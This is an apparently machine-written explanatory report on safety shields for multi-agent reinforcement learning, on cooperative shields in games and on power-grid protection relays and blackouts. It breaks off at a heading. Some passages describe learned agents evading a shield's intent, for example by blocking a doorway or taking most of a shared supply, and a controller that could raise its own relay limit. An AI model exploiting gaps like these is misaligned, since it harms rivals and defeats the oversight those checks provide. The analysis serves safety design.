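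In one of the six test tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, walks through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary separate shields keep the runner out because a holder might leave its plate. A contract that forbids the holders from leaving lets the runner through.

The program tried up to 12,001 contracts per task and accepted at most 390. In the car platoon, it accepted 22 of 12,001. A selector then tested the accepted contracts during training and favoured those with the highest total reward. Agents using contracts earned more than agents with ordinary separate shields, where such shields existed, and came close to centrally controlled shielded agents. Each result rests on only three training runs, and all six tasks are cooperative. The safety proof does not depend on the agents' motives, because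 a mask restricts selfish agents too. But because the selector maximises total reward, it could choose a contract that gives one rival everything.

### An illustration: the agent in the doorway

Imagine a gridworld in which apples grow in a walled room with one doorway, a single square wide. Two agents, A and B, move one square at a time in four directions and cannot share a square. The designer wants to prevent attacks and chooses the rule

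$$\mathbf{G}(\text{rival in the beam's path}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{fire})$$

The shield masks the beam accordingly, so no agent ever hits another with it and the peace measure stays at its maximum.

Agent A can still stand in the doorway. Each move complies with the rule, but B cannot reach an apple while A stays there, just as if A had repeatedly shot B. A can even leave to pick apples, as long as it can always get back to the doorway before B arrives. Adding a collision shield like the one in the corridor example makes matters worse for B, because the shield holds B back and penalises it each time it tries to enter.

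A wider rule could require A to leave the doorway as soon as B is waiting on the square outside:

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{A in doorway}\wedge\text{B waiting})\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\neg(\text{A in doorway})\big)$$

Agent A can comply by stepping back onto the square just inside, which is the only way on from the doorway. B can then enter the doorway, but A still blocks it from going further.

The designer could therefore treat the outer square, the doorway and the inner square as a passage, and ban any agent from it while another is outside the room. This stops all the blockades described so far, but it also stops both agents from ever getting in. Whoever goes first has to cross the passage while the other is outside, so the rule blocks harmless crossings as well as harmful waiting.

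Allowing three steps in a row in the passage fixes this, because three steps are just enough to cross. Agent A can still delay B, but B can move up each time A has to step aside. The shield still forbids some harmless moves. Suppose B is 20 squares away and A tries to stand on the inner square for 15 steps while an apple beside it grows back. A would be gone before B arrived, but the shield makes it leave after three steps, so it loses 12 harmless steps. Counting only the steps when B is nearby would avoid most of this loss, but A's shield would then need B's position. It would also have to treat B as waiting when B was only passing by.

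Adding a third agent, C, means that A can get trapped in the doorway. If B is outside and C is on the inner square, A cannot leave in either direction and will break the rule after three steps. A shield that plans ahead has to keep A out of the doorway whenever the other two could block both sides. If each agent has its own shield, which must allow for anything the others might do, all three may have to stay away from the door.

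Adalat and colleagues encountered this problem in two tasks that forbid blocking. In a simulated warehouse, an empty robot must not stay in front of one that is carrying a requested shelf. In a routing task, agents must keep off squares reserved for another agent's route. No ordinary separate shields exist for either rule. The owner of a route cannot push another agent off it, and in the warehouse a robot's mask can end up with no permitted action. Contracts solved both problems by requiring the potential blocker to give way. In the routing task, however, the researchers had reserved the contested square for one agent in advance. Agents competing for a doorway without such a reservation would also need a rule about whose turn it is.

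In the task with plates and doors, the program checks whether the runner has a way back by searching for a path around walls and closed doors. It ignores the other agents' positions, so it would not count a teammate standing in the only path as blocking it.

### Errors in the model

The guarantee covers only behaviour that the model includes. If the real inflow to the water tank could reach 3 litres per second, rather than the model's maximum of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres in three seconds and cause an overflow. The shield would still allow the valve to open, because in its model the level could not pass 99 litres.

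In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the controller automatically wins the game once observations contradict the model. Every later state counts as safe, so the shield, taken literally, permits every action from then on. This makes sense in the proof, where a controller only has to succeed in systems that match the model. In a real plant, a designer would want a contradiction to trigger a fallback, such as closing the valve, or would add a protection relay that acts on measured values.

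When agents compete, the shield's model also has to include every action a rival can take. A shield designed for rivals that move one square per step may let an agent enter a position where it cannot escape a rival that moves two.

A shield can also enforce its rule while the agents achieve nothing useful. For example, two agents that meet in a narrow corridor can stand still forever without colliding. The designer can sometimes write the rule to forbid such deadlocks, as Adalat and colleagues did for trains that meet on a single track. The shields then have to plan ahead so that one train waits before the two block each other.

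### Running the policy without its shield

Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a replacement shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the designer penalises unsafe proposals. Without a penalty, the agent may have learned to propose them freely. Suppose a shield always changed "fire" to "stand still" when a rival was in the beam's path, and the agent received the same reward for proposing either action. The agent would then value the two actions equally in that situation. If it preferred them to all others and broke ties at random, it would fire half the time once the shield was off.

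Masking can leave a similar gap. The agent never tries an action in the states where it is masked as unsafe, so training never corrects its estimate of that action there. A neural network that has learned that firing at empty squares is harmless may apply the same estimate to squares with a rival in them. Penalising unsafe proposals, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do, gives the agent some reason to avoid them on its own, but only in situations similar to those it met in training.

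A designer can measure this dependence by running the finished policy in a simulator with and without the shield and comparing the number of violations. Counting how often a replacement shield intervenes late in training also helps, but a low count may mean that the agent no longer gains from attacking or that it has found a permitted way to get the same result. For example, an agent that holds the doorway has little reason to propose firing, so its shield could record no interventions while its rival gets no apples.

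## Shields that enforce cooperation, and shields on only some agents

Most shields are meant to prevent accidents such as collisions and overflowing tanks. A designer can also use a shield to enforce cooperation by defining selfish behaviour as a violation. Obeying such a rule may reduce an agent's reward, so it matters much more than with a rule against accidents whether the agent's rivals must obey it too.

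### Reweighting a policy

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested cooperative rules in several games. They used a probabilistic logic shield, a type that Yang and colleagues introduced for single agents in 2023, and call the multi-agent version SMARL (shielded multi-agent reinforcement learning). This shield does not simply allow or forbid each action. It estimates how likely the action is to satisfy the rule and adjusts the policy's probabilities to match:

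$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{safe}\mid s)}\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the original probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The denominator is the probability that the original policy satisfies the rule, which is the sum of $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ over all actions.

Suppose an agent would fire with probability 0.5, move with probability 0.3 and stand still with probability 0.2, and these actions satisfy the rule with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 1. The denominator is $0.05+0.27+0.2=0.52$. The chance of firing drops to $0.05/0.52$, or about 0.1, while the chance of moving rises to about 0.52 and the chance of standing still to about 0.38.

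The agent still fires about one step in ten. Chatterji and Acar proved only that the shielded policy is at least as likely to satisfy the rule as the original, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues' shield prevents all violations if its model is correct. When every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the probabilistic shield works like a mask.

The designer writes the rule in ProbLog, a programming language for logical statements with probabilities attached. The formula works for any behaviour the designer wants to encourage, even if the alternative is not dangerous. In the stag hunt, for example, the cooperative rule is a single line that defines hunting hare as unsafe.

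### Choosing between equilibria

In the stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Each gets 5 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. In one equilibrium, each player hunts stag 60% of the time and averages 2.6, which implies that a player who hunts stag alone gets −1 while the other player gets 3.

Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than 60% of the time. Agents that start by choosing at random hunt stag less often than that, which probably explains why the unshielded agents settled on hare. The table gives average rewards in test games over five training runs, per step in the stag hunt and per episode in the centipede game.

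| Game | Learning method | No shield | Cooperative shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | PPO | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Centipede | PPO | 42.8 | 100.5 |
| Centipede | Q-learning, two versions | 34.7 and 30.1 | 100.5 in both |

The shield left the agents only one action, hunting stag, so they did not have to learn to cooperate. But their rewards support the behaviour it enforces, because the shield moved them from one equilibrium to a better one, in which neither can gain by switching to hare.

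Chatterji and Acar also built a shield for the 60% equilibrium. It compares an agent's last 50 actions with the target mix and treats each action as less safe the further its frequency is from the target. Agents with this shield hunted stag 58% of the time and averaged 2.63. The formula alone doesn't seem to explain this result, because with two actions the two gaps are always equal, so it would leave the policy unchanged. The paper mentions normalising the gaps, which may account for the effect.

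In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop while a pot grows. A player who stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half the pot minus 1. In the usual analysis, whoever moves last gains by stopping, so the player before should stop first, and the same reasoning leads the first player to stop at the opening move. The shield prevents this by forbidding players to stop.

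The payoffs in this version make this another choice between equilibria, so players aren't forced to act against their interests. The pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 with each decision to continue. At the last decision it holds 199, so stopping pays $199/2+1=100.5$. Continuing raises the pot to 201, and an equal split also pays 100.5. The last player therefore loses nothing by continuing, and at every earlier decision, the player does better by continuing.

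Unshielded agents rarely discovered this. When both choose at random, they get past each round with probability 0.25 and reach the fifth in only about 0.4% of games. Stopping early brings a small but dependable reward, and most pairs of Q-learners settled for it.

### Forcing cooperation that does not pay

The extended public goods game includes a conflict between individual and group interests. In the two-player version, each player has two coins and either keeps them or puts them in a pot. The game multiplies the pot by $f$ and splits it equally, so contributing two coins returns $f$ coins to each player. The group gains if $f$ is above 1, but the contributor gains only if $f$ is above 2.

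The multiplier $f$ varies from round to round with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and the agents see it before they choose. The shield keeps a running estimate of $\mu$. It favours contributing if the estimate is at least 1 and keeping the coins otherwise, but more weakly in rounds when $f$ is far from the estimate.

The table shows average earnings per round, calculated from these rules. The "selfish" column assumes that both players contribute only when $f$ is above 2.

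| Mean multiplier | Both always keep | Both always contribute | Both selfish | Shield favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | Keeping |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Either, depending on the estimate |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | Contributing |
| 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 4.8 | Contributing |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 10.0 | Contributing |

In the experiments, unshielded agents learned to keep their coins when $f$ was below 1 and contribute when it was above 2. Shielded agents contributed more consistently and generally earned at least as much. When $f$ averaged 0.5, they earned slightly less because they passed up the occasional round with a high multiplier. The calculated figures suggest that constant cooperation adds little when $f$ averages 1.5, since agents that respond to each round do about as well.

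Chatterji and Acar describe the shield as guiding agents towards the equilibrium of the average game, but this is wrong for a mean of 1.5, where the average game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two contributors get 3 each, but one who switches to keeping gets 3.5, so the only equilibrium is for both to keep their coins. The shield therefore forces cooperation that the agents' rewards do not support. If the designer removed it, each agent would have a reason to stop contributing, whereas two agents that have settled on hunting stag would have no reason to switch.

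### Shielding some of the agents

Chatterji and Acar then varied the number of shielded agents in a group of five from zero to five. In the public goods game, the shielded agents always contributed. As more agents were shielded, the group contributed more, and it also earned more when the mean multiplier was between 1 and 5.

That does not mean the shielded agents did well. Suppose each of the five has two coins and the multiplier is 2.5, so every contribution pays 1 to each member of the group. The payoffs are then:

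| Shielded agents | Each shielded agent gets | Each unshielded agent gets if it keeps its coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

An unshielded agent always gets 2 more than a shielded one. A lone shielded agent would be better off in a group where nobody contributed. The commons game produced a similar gap when one agent kept its beam and the other eleven had none.

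Some unshielded agents in the experiments became more cooperative, mainly when they shared neural networks with shielded ones. This also happened in a gridworld stag hunt, where the shield steers agents to the stag, makes them wait for a partner and then has them hunt together. When there were two agents and both were shielded, the average reward per episode rose from 16 to 393. Groups of five caught more stags with each additional shielded agent, and the increase was largest when all five used the same network.

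This is unsurprising because the agents share a network, so when training adjusts it after a shielded agent cooperates, unshielded agents also act differently. In the public goods game, this happened even at a mean multiplier of 0.5, where contributing lowers an agent's own reward. A designer who trains the whole group may therefore need fewer shields, but rival companies' controllers do not share a network.

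### Taking advantage of a cautious agent

If an agent always gives way to avoid a collision, a rival can get past by threatening to collide. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) makes this argument about pedestrians crossing in front of automated cars. The crossing is a game of Chicken in which both sides lose if neither yields, but a player who is sure the other will yield can safely go first.

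A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver takes a small risk that the driver is drunk or distracted. Suppose waiting takes five seconds, and the pedestrian considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about five in a million. If a car always stops in time, that chance is zero, so any pedestrian can cross whenever they like. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that automated cars might also cut in front of one another, because the other car will reliably brake.

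Evidence on pedestrians gives this some support. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a review and study of crossing decisions, describes a survey by Zhao and colleagues in which 493 people in Australia said they were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. The survey measured stated intentions, and studies of behaviour have mixed results. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites one that found no difference between the two kinds of car. In another, people usually stepped out without hesitation in front of a car that seemed to have no driver, but were more careful if it drove aggressively.

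Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a car that did not always yield. As the car and a pedestrian approached the same point, the car's controller repeatedly chose between full and half speed. It became more likely to slow down as they got closer, but there was always some chance it would choose full speed. A passenger could cut the power at any time. The 27 participants each made 20 crossings, and the pedestrian eventually won 57% of the conflicts. This figure is weak evidence of who had the advantage, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a loss.

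The passenger had to make an emergency stop in only three of 540 crossings, at very low speeds. All three participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the passenger's reactions and would have been less aggressive without this safety feature. They were exploiting a guarantee of safety, much as Millard-Ball predicted, but there was no comparison with a car that always yields.

In other experiments, shielding one agent helped it beat its opponent. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, shielded one of two snakes in a computer game where each races to eat five apples of its own colour. The shielded snake won about 96% of games and never lost through a collision, while an unshielded learner won 54%. In a gridworld in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an adversary kept catching an unshielded agent, but a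 shielded one learned to avoid capture and reach its goal.

Avoiding crashes and capture is useful, but the snake experiment gave the opponent little opportunity to exploit the shielded snake's caution. The opponent chose its route using fixed probabilities, which the shield's model already included, so it could not learn to charge at the shielded snake to make it turn away. It also had no use for the apples the shielded snake left behind. A better test would let an unshielded rival learn against a shielded agent while both compete for the same food.

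*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) proves that in zero-sum games where each player has a perfect safety filter, learning to play through the filters does not necessarily make a player easier to exploit if both players take safety into account. A perfect filter is a shield that always outputs a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. Chicken against a reckless rival differs from this setting because a crash hurts both players, so the game is not zero-sum, and the rival is not trying to stay safe.

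### Shielding everyone, or punishing those who cheat

If every agent has the same cooperative shield, nobody can profit by ignoring it. In the five-player example, everyone gets 5 instead of the 2 they would get if they all kept their coins. But an owner who secretly switches off one agent's shield raises that agent's payoff to 6 and lowers everyone else's to 4. This is easy to prevent when one owner controls all the agents, but when there are several owners, someone has to inspect the controllers to check that they are running the approved software.

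Retaliation can work without inspections. Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed having some agents punish offenders. They assume that punishers can see or learn about violations, and that newcomers know about the threat and respond rationally. Under these assumptions, the threat is enough to prevent violations, so nobody has to carry it out.

The share of punishers needed to enforce a rule depends on the rule itself. In one of the games, two players get 0 each if both hold back. If only one holds back, it loses 10 and the other gains 10. If neither does, both lose 5. Enforcing a rule that both must hold back requires punishers to make up more than two-thirds of the agents an offender meets. If the rule instead assigns one player at random to go first, more than one-third is enough, because the player told to go first already has the best outcome and the one told to hold back can gain only 5 by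 cheating. For agents competing for a doorway, this suggests that assigning turns would be easier to enforce than asking everyone to hold back.

Learning agents may not understand a threat until they have experienced the punishment. Brafman and Tennenholtz studied this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a Q-learning agent got 10 for mutual cooperation and 13 for exploiting a cooperator. A partner that always cooperates therefore teaches the learner to defect. Tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's previous move, brought cooperation close to 100%, but only if the learner remembered the last round and kept trying different actions. Tit-for-tat gave disappointing results with learners that had no memory, because they could not connect a punishment with their previous action.

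A shield that blocks every shot at a rival also stops an agent from using the beam to punish an attacker. The designer could allow shots at any agent that has fired in the last 50 steps, but this would require reliable records of who fired at whom, and two agents could renew each other's permission indefinitely by firing back. Punishing also takes time that an agent could spend collecting food, so each owner would prefer to leave punishment to someone else's agent.

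It is not acceptable for a car to punish pedestrians by hitting them. Soni and Fox suggest that a car could instead discourage people from stepping out by coming uncomfortably close without touching them. Millard-Ball mentions fences along the road and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. These would deter people regardless of who owns the approaching car, but fences would also stop them from crossing when the road is empty.

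## Protection relays: how they limit controllers and how they can spread a failure

A protection relay trips on measured quantities such as current, so it works without the cooperation of the controllers it restricts. This makes it a strong safeguard against physical damage, whatever a controller has learned to do. But disconnecting equipment changes conditions for everything still connected, and in several large blackouts, protection systems that worked as set helped the failure spread.

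### From measurement to circuit breaker

A power line may carry more than 1,000 amperes at hundreds of thousands of volts, so instrument transformers produce small copies of the current and voltage. The relay compares these copies with its settings. If they stay beyond a limit for long enough, the relay energises a coil in the circuit breaker, a heavy-duty switch, which opens and cuts the current. Engineers call this disconnection a trip, and a short circuit or similar failure a fault. A relay and breaker can disconnect a fault in less than a tenth of a second.

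The relay is independent because it shares as little as possible with the controller. It usually has its own measurements and settings, direct wiring to the breaker, and a battery in case the grid fails. If a broken sensor or a badly learned policy makes a controller set its output too high, the relay still responds to the resulting current. Modern digital relays weaken this separation somewhat because engineers can change their settings over a network, so a controller with access to those settings could raise its own limit.

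Unlike a software shield, a relay responds to what has already happened, so it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the controller's behaviour correctly. But it can act only after a measured quantity has crossed its limit, so the equipment has to withstand the excess for a short time.

### Overcurrent relays and the inverse curve

The simplest relays trip on high current. A cable can carry a moderate overload for a while before it overheats, and many motors draw several times their normal current when they start. A relay that tripped instantly would cause needless outages, so overcurrent relays often wait, and they wait longer when the excess is small. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, defines several curves for this purpose. Its standard inverse curve gives the tripping time in seconds as

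$$t=\text{TMS}\times\frac{0.14}{(I/I_s)^{0.02}-1}$$

where $I$ is the measured current, $I_s$ is the current setting, and TMS, the time multiplier setting, scales the whole curve. With TMS at 1, the times are:

| Current, as a multiple of the setting | Time to trip |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Never |
| 1.05 | 143 seconds |
| 1.5 | 17 seconds |
| 2 | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 4.3 seconds |
| 10 | 3.0 seconds |

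Because the exponent is small, $(I/I_s)^{0.02}-1$ is close to $0.02\ln(I/I_s)$, and the tripping time is roughly $7\,\text{TMS}/\ln(I/I_s)$. The logarithm approaches zero as the current falls towards the setting, so the tripping time grows without limit, and the relay never trips at currents below the setting.

Engineers choose different multipliers so that the relay closest to a fault trips first. Suppose two relays with the same current setting protect a line, one near the source with a TMS of 0.2 and one further along with a TMS of 0.1. A fault beyond the second relay sends ten times the set current through both. The second relay trips after 0.30 seconds, and the first would have tripped after 0.59 seconds, so customers between the two keep their supply. The relays don't need to communicate, but someone has to choose their settings together.

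### The same current, divided differently

An overcurrent relay limits the total current, regardless of who draws it. For example, two buildings, A and B, might share a cable whose relay has a setting of 400 amperes and a TMS of 1. Each draws 200 amperes until A's controller raises A's demand to 300. The total of 500 amperes is 1.25 times the setting, so the relay cuts off both buildings after 31 seconds, even though B's demand did not change.

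B's controller could prevent this by cutting its own demand to 90 amperes. The total would then be 390, so the relay would not trip. The cable would be just as safe if each building drew 195, but at 90 B has lost more than half its supply. The relay prevents either building from overheating the cable, as intended, but it does not stop one from taking most of the capacity, and a controller that learned to do so could stay below the setting indefinitely.

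### Distance and differential relays

A high-voltage line needs a relay that can roughly locate a fault. A distance relay, also called an impedance relay, does this using the ratio $Z=V/I$, called the apparent impedance. During a fault, current rises and voltage falls, so the ratio drops sharply. The closer the fault is to the relay, the lower the ratio, because less of the line's impedance lies between them. On a line with an impedance of 50 ohms, for example, a solid short circuit halfway along gives a reading of about 25 ohms.

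*Cascade Stage of the Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) describes how such a relay divides the grid into three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, with a slight delay that gives other relays time to clear faults on the next line. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and waits one to two seconds. It is a backup for faults elsewhere that another relay or breaker has failed to clear.

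A relay whose zone reaches further trips at a higher impedance, so it is more likely to trip under heavy load when there is no fault. Like a short circuit, an overloaded line at low voltage has high current and a low ratio of voltage to current, which the relay reads as low impedance. The relay does not separately measure whether a short circuit exists.

Differential relays avoid this confusion by comparing the current that enters a piece of equipment with the current that leaves it. If 1,000 amperes enter and 1,000 leave, the difference is zero, no matter how heavy the load is. If only 400 leave, 600 are escaping through a fault inside, and the relay trips. This method identifies the faulty equipment precisely, but it requires measurements from every end of the equipment and doesn't protect against overload. It also can't detect an unfair division of supply, because the current flowing to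 a customer who takes too much still enters and leaves the equipment normally.

### Cutting off customers to save the grid

Other relays protect the balance between supply and demand across a whole area. North American generators turn in step to produce current that alternates at 60 hertz (60 cycles a second). If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Under-frequency relays then disconnect blocks of customers, which is called load shedding.

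At the time of the 2003 blackout, the rules required schemes that could shed at least 25 to 30% of an area's load in steps, generally starting at 59.3 hertz. The last step came just above 57.5 hertz, where generators' own relays disconnected them to prevent damage. The schemes had to disconnect customers before that happened, because losing a generator would make the shortage worse. Customers in the chosen blocks lost power whether or not they had contributed to the shortage.

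Under-voltage load shedding works similarly but responds to local voltage, typically when it drops to around 90% of normal for several seconds. The Cleveland and Akron area had no such scheme in 2003. The Task Force estimated that shedding 1,500 megawatts there early enough might have prevented the blackout.

Some schemes respond to a specific event and act on equipment far away. One in New Brunswick was meant to disconnect generators if the province lost its link to New England, because their power would then have nowhere to go. In 2003, a power surge triggered the scheme while the link was intact, and 380 megawatts of generation went offline. The investigators considered whether such schemes could have separated regions before the disturbance reached them. They advised against it because the separation could itself cause damaging swings, and because no signal that day would have triggered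 it in time.

### Learning controllers inside a layered system

In an industrial plant, a learning controller normally has several other layers of systems around it. The Purdue model, a common way to describe these layers, arranges equipment by its distance from the physical process. Sensors and motors are at level 0, and the local controllers that regulate them are at level 1. Level 2 supervises part of a site, level 3 supervises the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 contain ordinary business systems.

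CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses this model to show where AI may fit. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other US and foreign agencies. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. According to the guidance, predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3, for tasks such as detecting faults or recommending maintenance, and large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5.

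Data-centre cooling is a well-known case of closer control. In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a learned controller that took readings from the cooling plant every five minutes and chose settings it predicted would save energy. The site's own control system checked these settings against the operators' limits before applying them, and operators could return the plant to ordinary automatic control. Electrical protection on a pump or chiller adds a further layer that doesn't depend on the software check or the operators.

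The layers work at very different speeds. An operator may notice a bad recommendation within minutes but cannot react to a short circuit in hundredths of a second. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It recommends thresholds at which a plant switches back to non-AI systems, and mechanisms that return control to ordinary automation or people. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

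The guidance also warns that adding AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that attackers could manipulate a model to bypass safety measures. This supports denying the controller access to relay settings. The advice is voluntary and mainly helps each owner protect its own plant. An owner can follow it fully and still have a controller that takes more than its share of a common supply, or equipment that disconnects when the grid needs it to stay connected.

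### The 2003 blackout: overloads that looked like faults

The grid events that follow are relevant because protection that saved one party's equipment, or acted on one line's measurements, increased the strain on everyone else. None of them involved learned aggression, such as a controller discovering that it could gain by cutting off a rival.

By 16:05 on 14 August 2003, northern Ohio had already lost several transmission lines, some of them after they touched untrimmed trees. Their power shifted to the remaining lines, including the Sammis-Star line, which was carrying more than its emergency rating at reduced voltage. The line had no fault, but the high current and low voltage brought the apparent impedance into the relay's zone 3, and the relay tripped the line as designed.

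Sammis-Star had been the last high-capacity path into northern Ohio from the southeast. Its loss pushed more power onto other lines, whose relays responded to the overloads in the same way. Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays set to do the same job. Some of the zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200% too far and had no intentional delay.

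Consumers Power, which maintained the lines with those Michigan relays, later cut the relays' reach from 88 ohms to 55. With the shorter reach, the lines can carry much more current during heavy use before the relays trip as if there were a fault. On a 345-kilovolt line, a relay with a reach of 88 ohms trips at about 2,260 amperes at full voltage, but at only 1,810 if voltage falls to 80%. With a reach of 55 ohms, it trips at about 3,620 and 2,900 amperes. These figures are rough because they ignore the angle between voltage and current, which a real relay also takes into account.

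The Task Force concluded that these relays did not cause the blackout but made it spread much faster and farther. If the relays had not tripped, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for up to 20 or 30 minutes before heating made them sag into something below. One Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. The investigators thought that a delay of between 15 minutes and an hour could have given operators time to recognise the problem and shed load. This is a judgement about what might have happened, though their computer model closely matched the measurements up to the point where the faster collapse began.

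### Generators that left too early

The generators' relays were more obviously there to protect the generators themselves. Low frequency can break a generator's turbine blades, and repairs are expensive, so its relays disconnect it when grid conditions become dangerous. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had gone offline, and tens of millions of people had lost power.

Some generators disconnected before they needed to. The Task Force found under-voltage relays set to trip generators at 90% of normal voltage or higher. It argued that the threshold, if a turbine needs one, should be no higher than 80%. Other settings disconnected generators before load shedding had finished. Each disconnection protected one generator but left fewer to supply the customers still connected, which lowered the frequency and voltage for the rest.

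Load shedding did not always bring demand back in line with generation. Around New York City, relays disconnected 7,115 megawatts of customer demand, but frequency kept falling and more generators tripped. Western New York had separated from most of Ontario but kept two large hydroelectric stations, and load shedding left it with too much generation. Frequency there climbed to 63.4 hertz, and the high frequency tripped several nuclear units.

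Relays also limited the damage, so it would be wrong to conclude that the grid would have done better without them. Long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early, which kept the disturbance out of most areas to the south. New England and the Canadian Maritime provinces separated with enough generation to keep most customers supplied. Protection also left generators in good condition to restart the grid. The trouble was that owners chose settings mostly for individual lines and machines. Nobody had coordinated, or intended to coordinate, the settings for lines, generators and load shedding to prevent a cascade.

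### Data centres that switch to their own supply

Customers also have protective equipment, and they can harm the grid by disconnecting from it. Even a brief drop in voltage can disrupt a data centre's servers and cooling equipment, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which switch almost instantly to batteries or a flywheel and can supply power until diesel generators start.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) describes a case in which many data centres did this together. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's large power grids. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia and caused a permanent fault. The line's relays correctly disconnected it, but automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it, since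 many faults clear by themselves. These attempts produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, but voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load dropped off the grid, although the utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. Most of the lasting loss came from protection schemes that count disturbances and move a data centre to its backup supply after a certain number, typically three within a minute. The third voltage drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts left the grid at that moment. Someone then had to switch the load back by hand, so it stayed off the grid for hours.

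Losing so much load at once leaves the grid with too much generation. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and to bring it down, operators had to disconnect capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC found no serious consequences but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres. Power Magazine pointed out that none of this corrective work appears as a problem in the data centre's own event log; from the owner's point of view, the protection had succeeded.

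NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) on cryptocurrency mining describes mining sites that, like data centres, reduced their load when voltage fell during faults that the grid's relays had cleared normally.

### A larger event in 2026

On 22 July 2026, Virginia had a similar event more than twice as large. According to a preliminary account by PJM, the regional grid operator, and the utility Dominion, relays correctly disconnected a 230-kilovolt line because of a mechanical failure. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts then switched to backup power, which caused voltage to rise. The high voltage triggered protection at other data centres, which switched another 1,099 megawatts to backup power.

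These two figures add up to 4,069 megawatts, but the account gives a total of about 3,800, and load across PJM fell by 3,779 megawatts overall. Some load may have returned between the waves, or the measurements may have been taken at different times, but the account does not explain the difference.

The second wave is the clearest evidence here that one party's protection can burden another. The data centres in that wave disconnected because the first group had raised the voltage by disconnecting. Neither group needed to gain from the other's trouble for this to happen, and the second group could not have stopped the first from disconnecting. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres were disconnecting too early in response to a fault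 that relays had cleared normally.

### The Iberian blackout: high voltage and departing generators

On 28 April 2025, high voltage contributed to a blackout across all of mainland Spain and Portugal. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900, and the cascade lasted roughly 90 seconds. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

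Voltage depends on the balance of reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Generators can keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but they stop doing so when they disconnect. Lightly loaded lines also tend to raise voltage. Generators that disconnect because voltage is too high can therefore raise it further for those still connected.

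According to Power Peak Digest's summary of the official investigators' earlier factual report, the sudden loss of more than 2.5 gigawatts from wind and solar plants contributed to excessive voltage, and more generators disconnected when voltage on the 400-kilovolt network exceeded 435 kilovolts. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* also mentions rooftop solar units whose inverters, which convert their output for the grid, disconnected to protect themselves.

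The loss of generation then lowered the frequency. Load shedding is the usual response to falling frequency, but it tends to raise voltage, as it did in Virginia, so it can worsen an overvoltage.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that the panel considered it the first blackout of its kind to result from excessive voltage.

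This case is less clear than the one in Ohio. The factual report linked some of the early generator trips to protection systems but left others unexplained, so it does not establish that every relay worked as set. Responsibility is also still disputed. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had a representative on the panel but denied wrongdoing.

### How often protection misoperates

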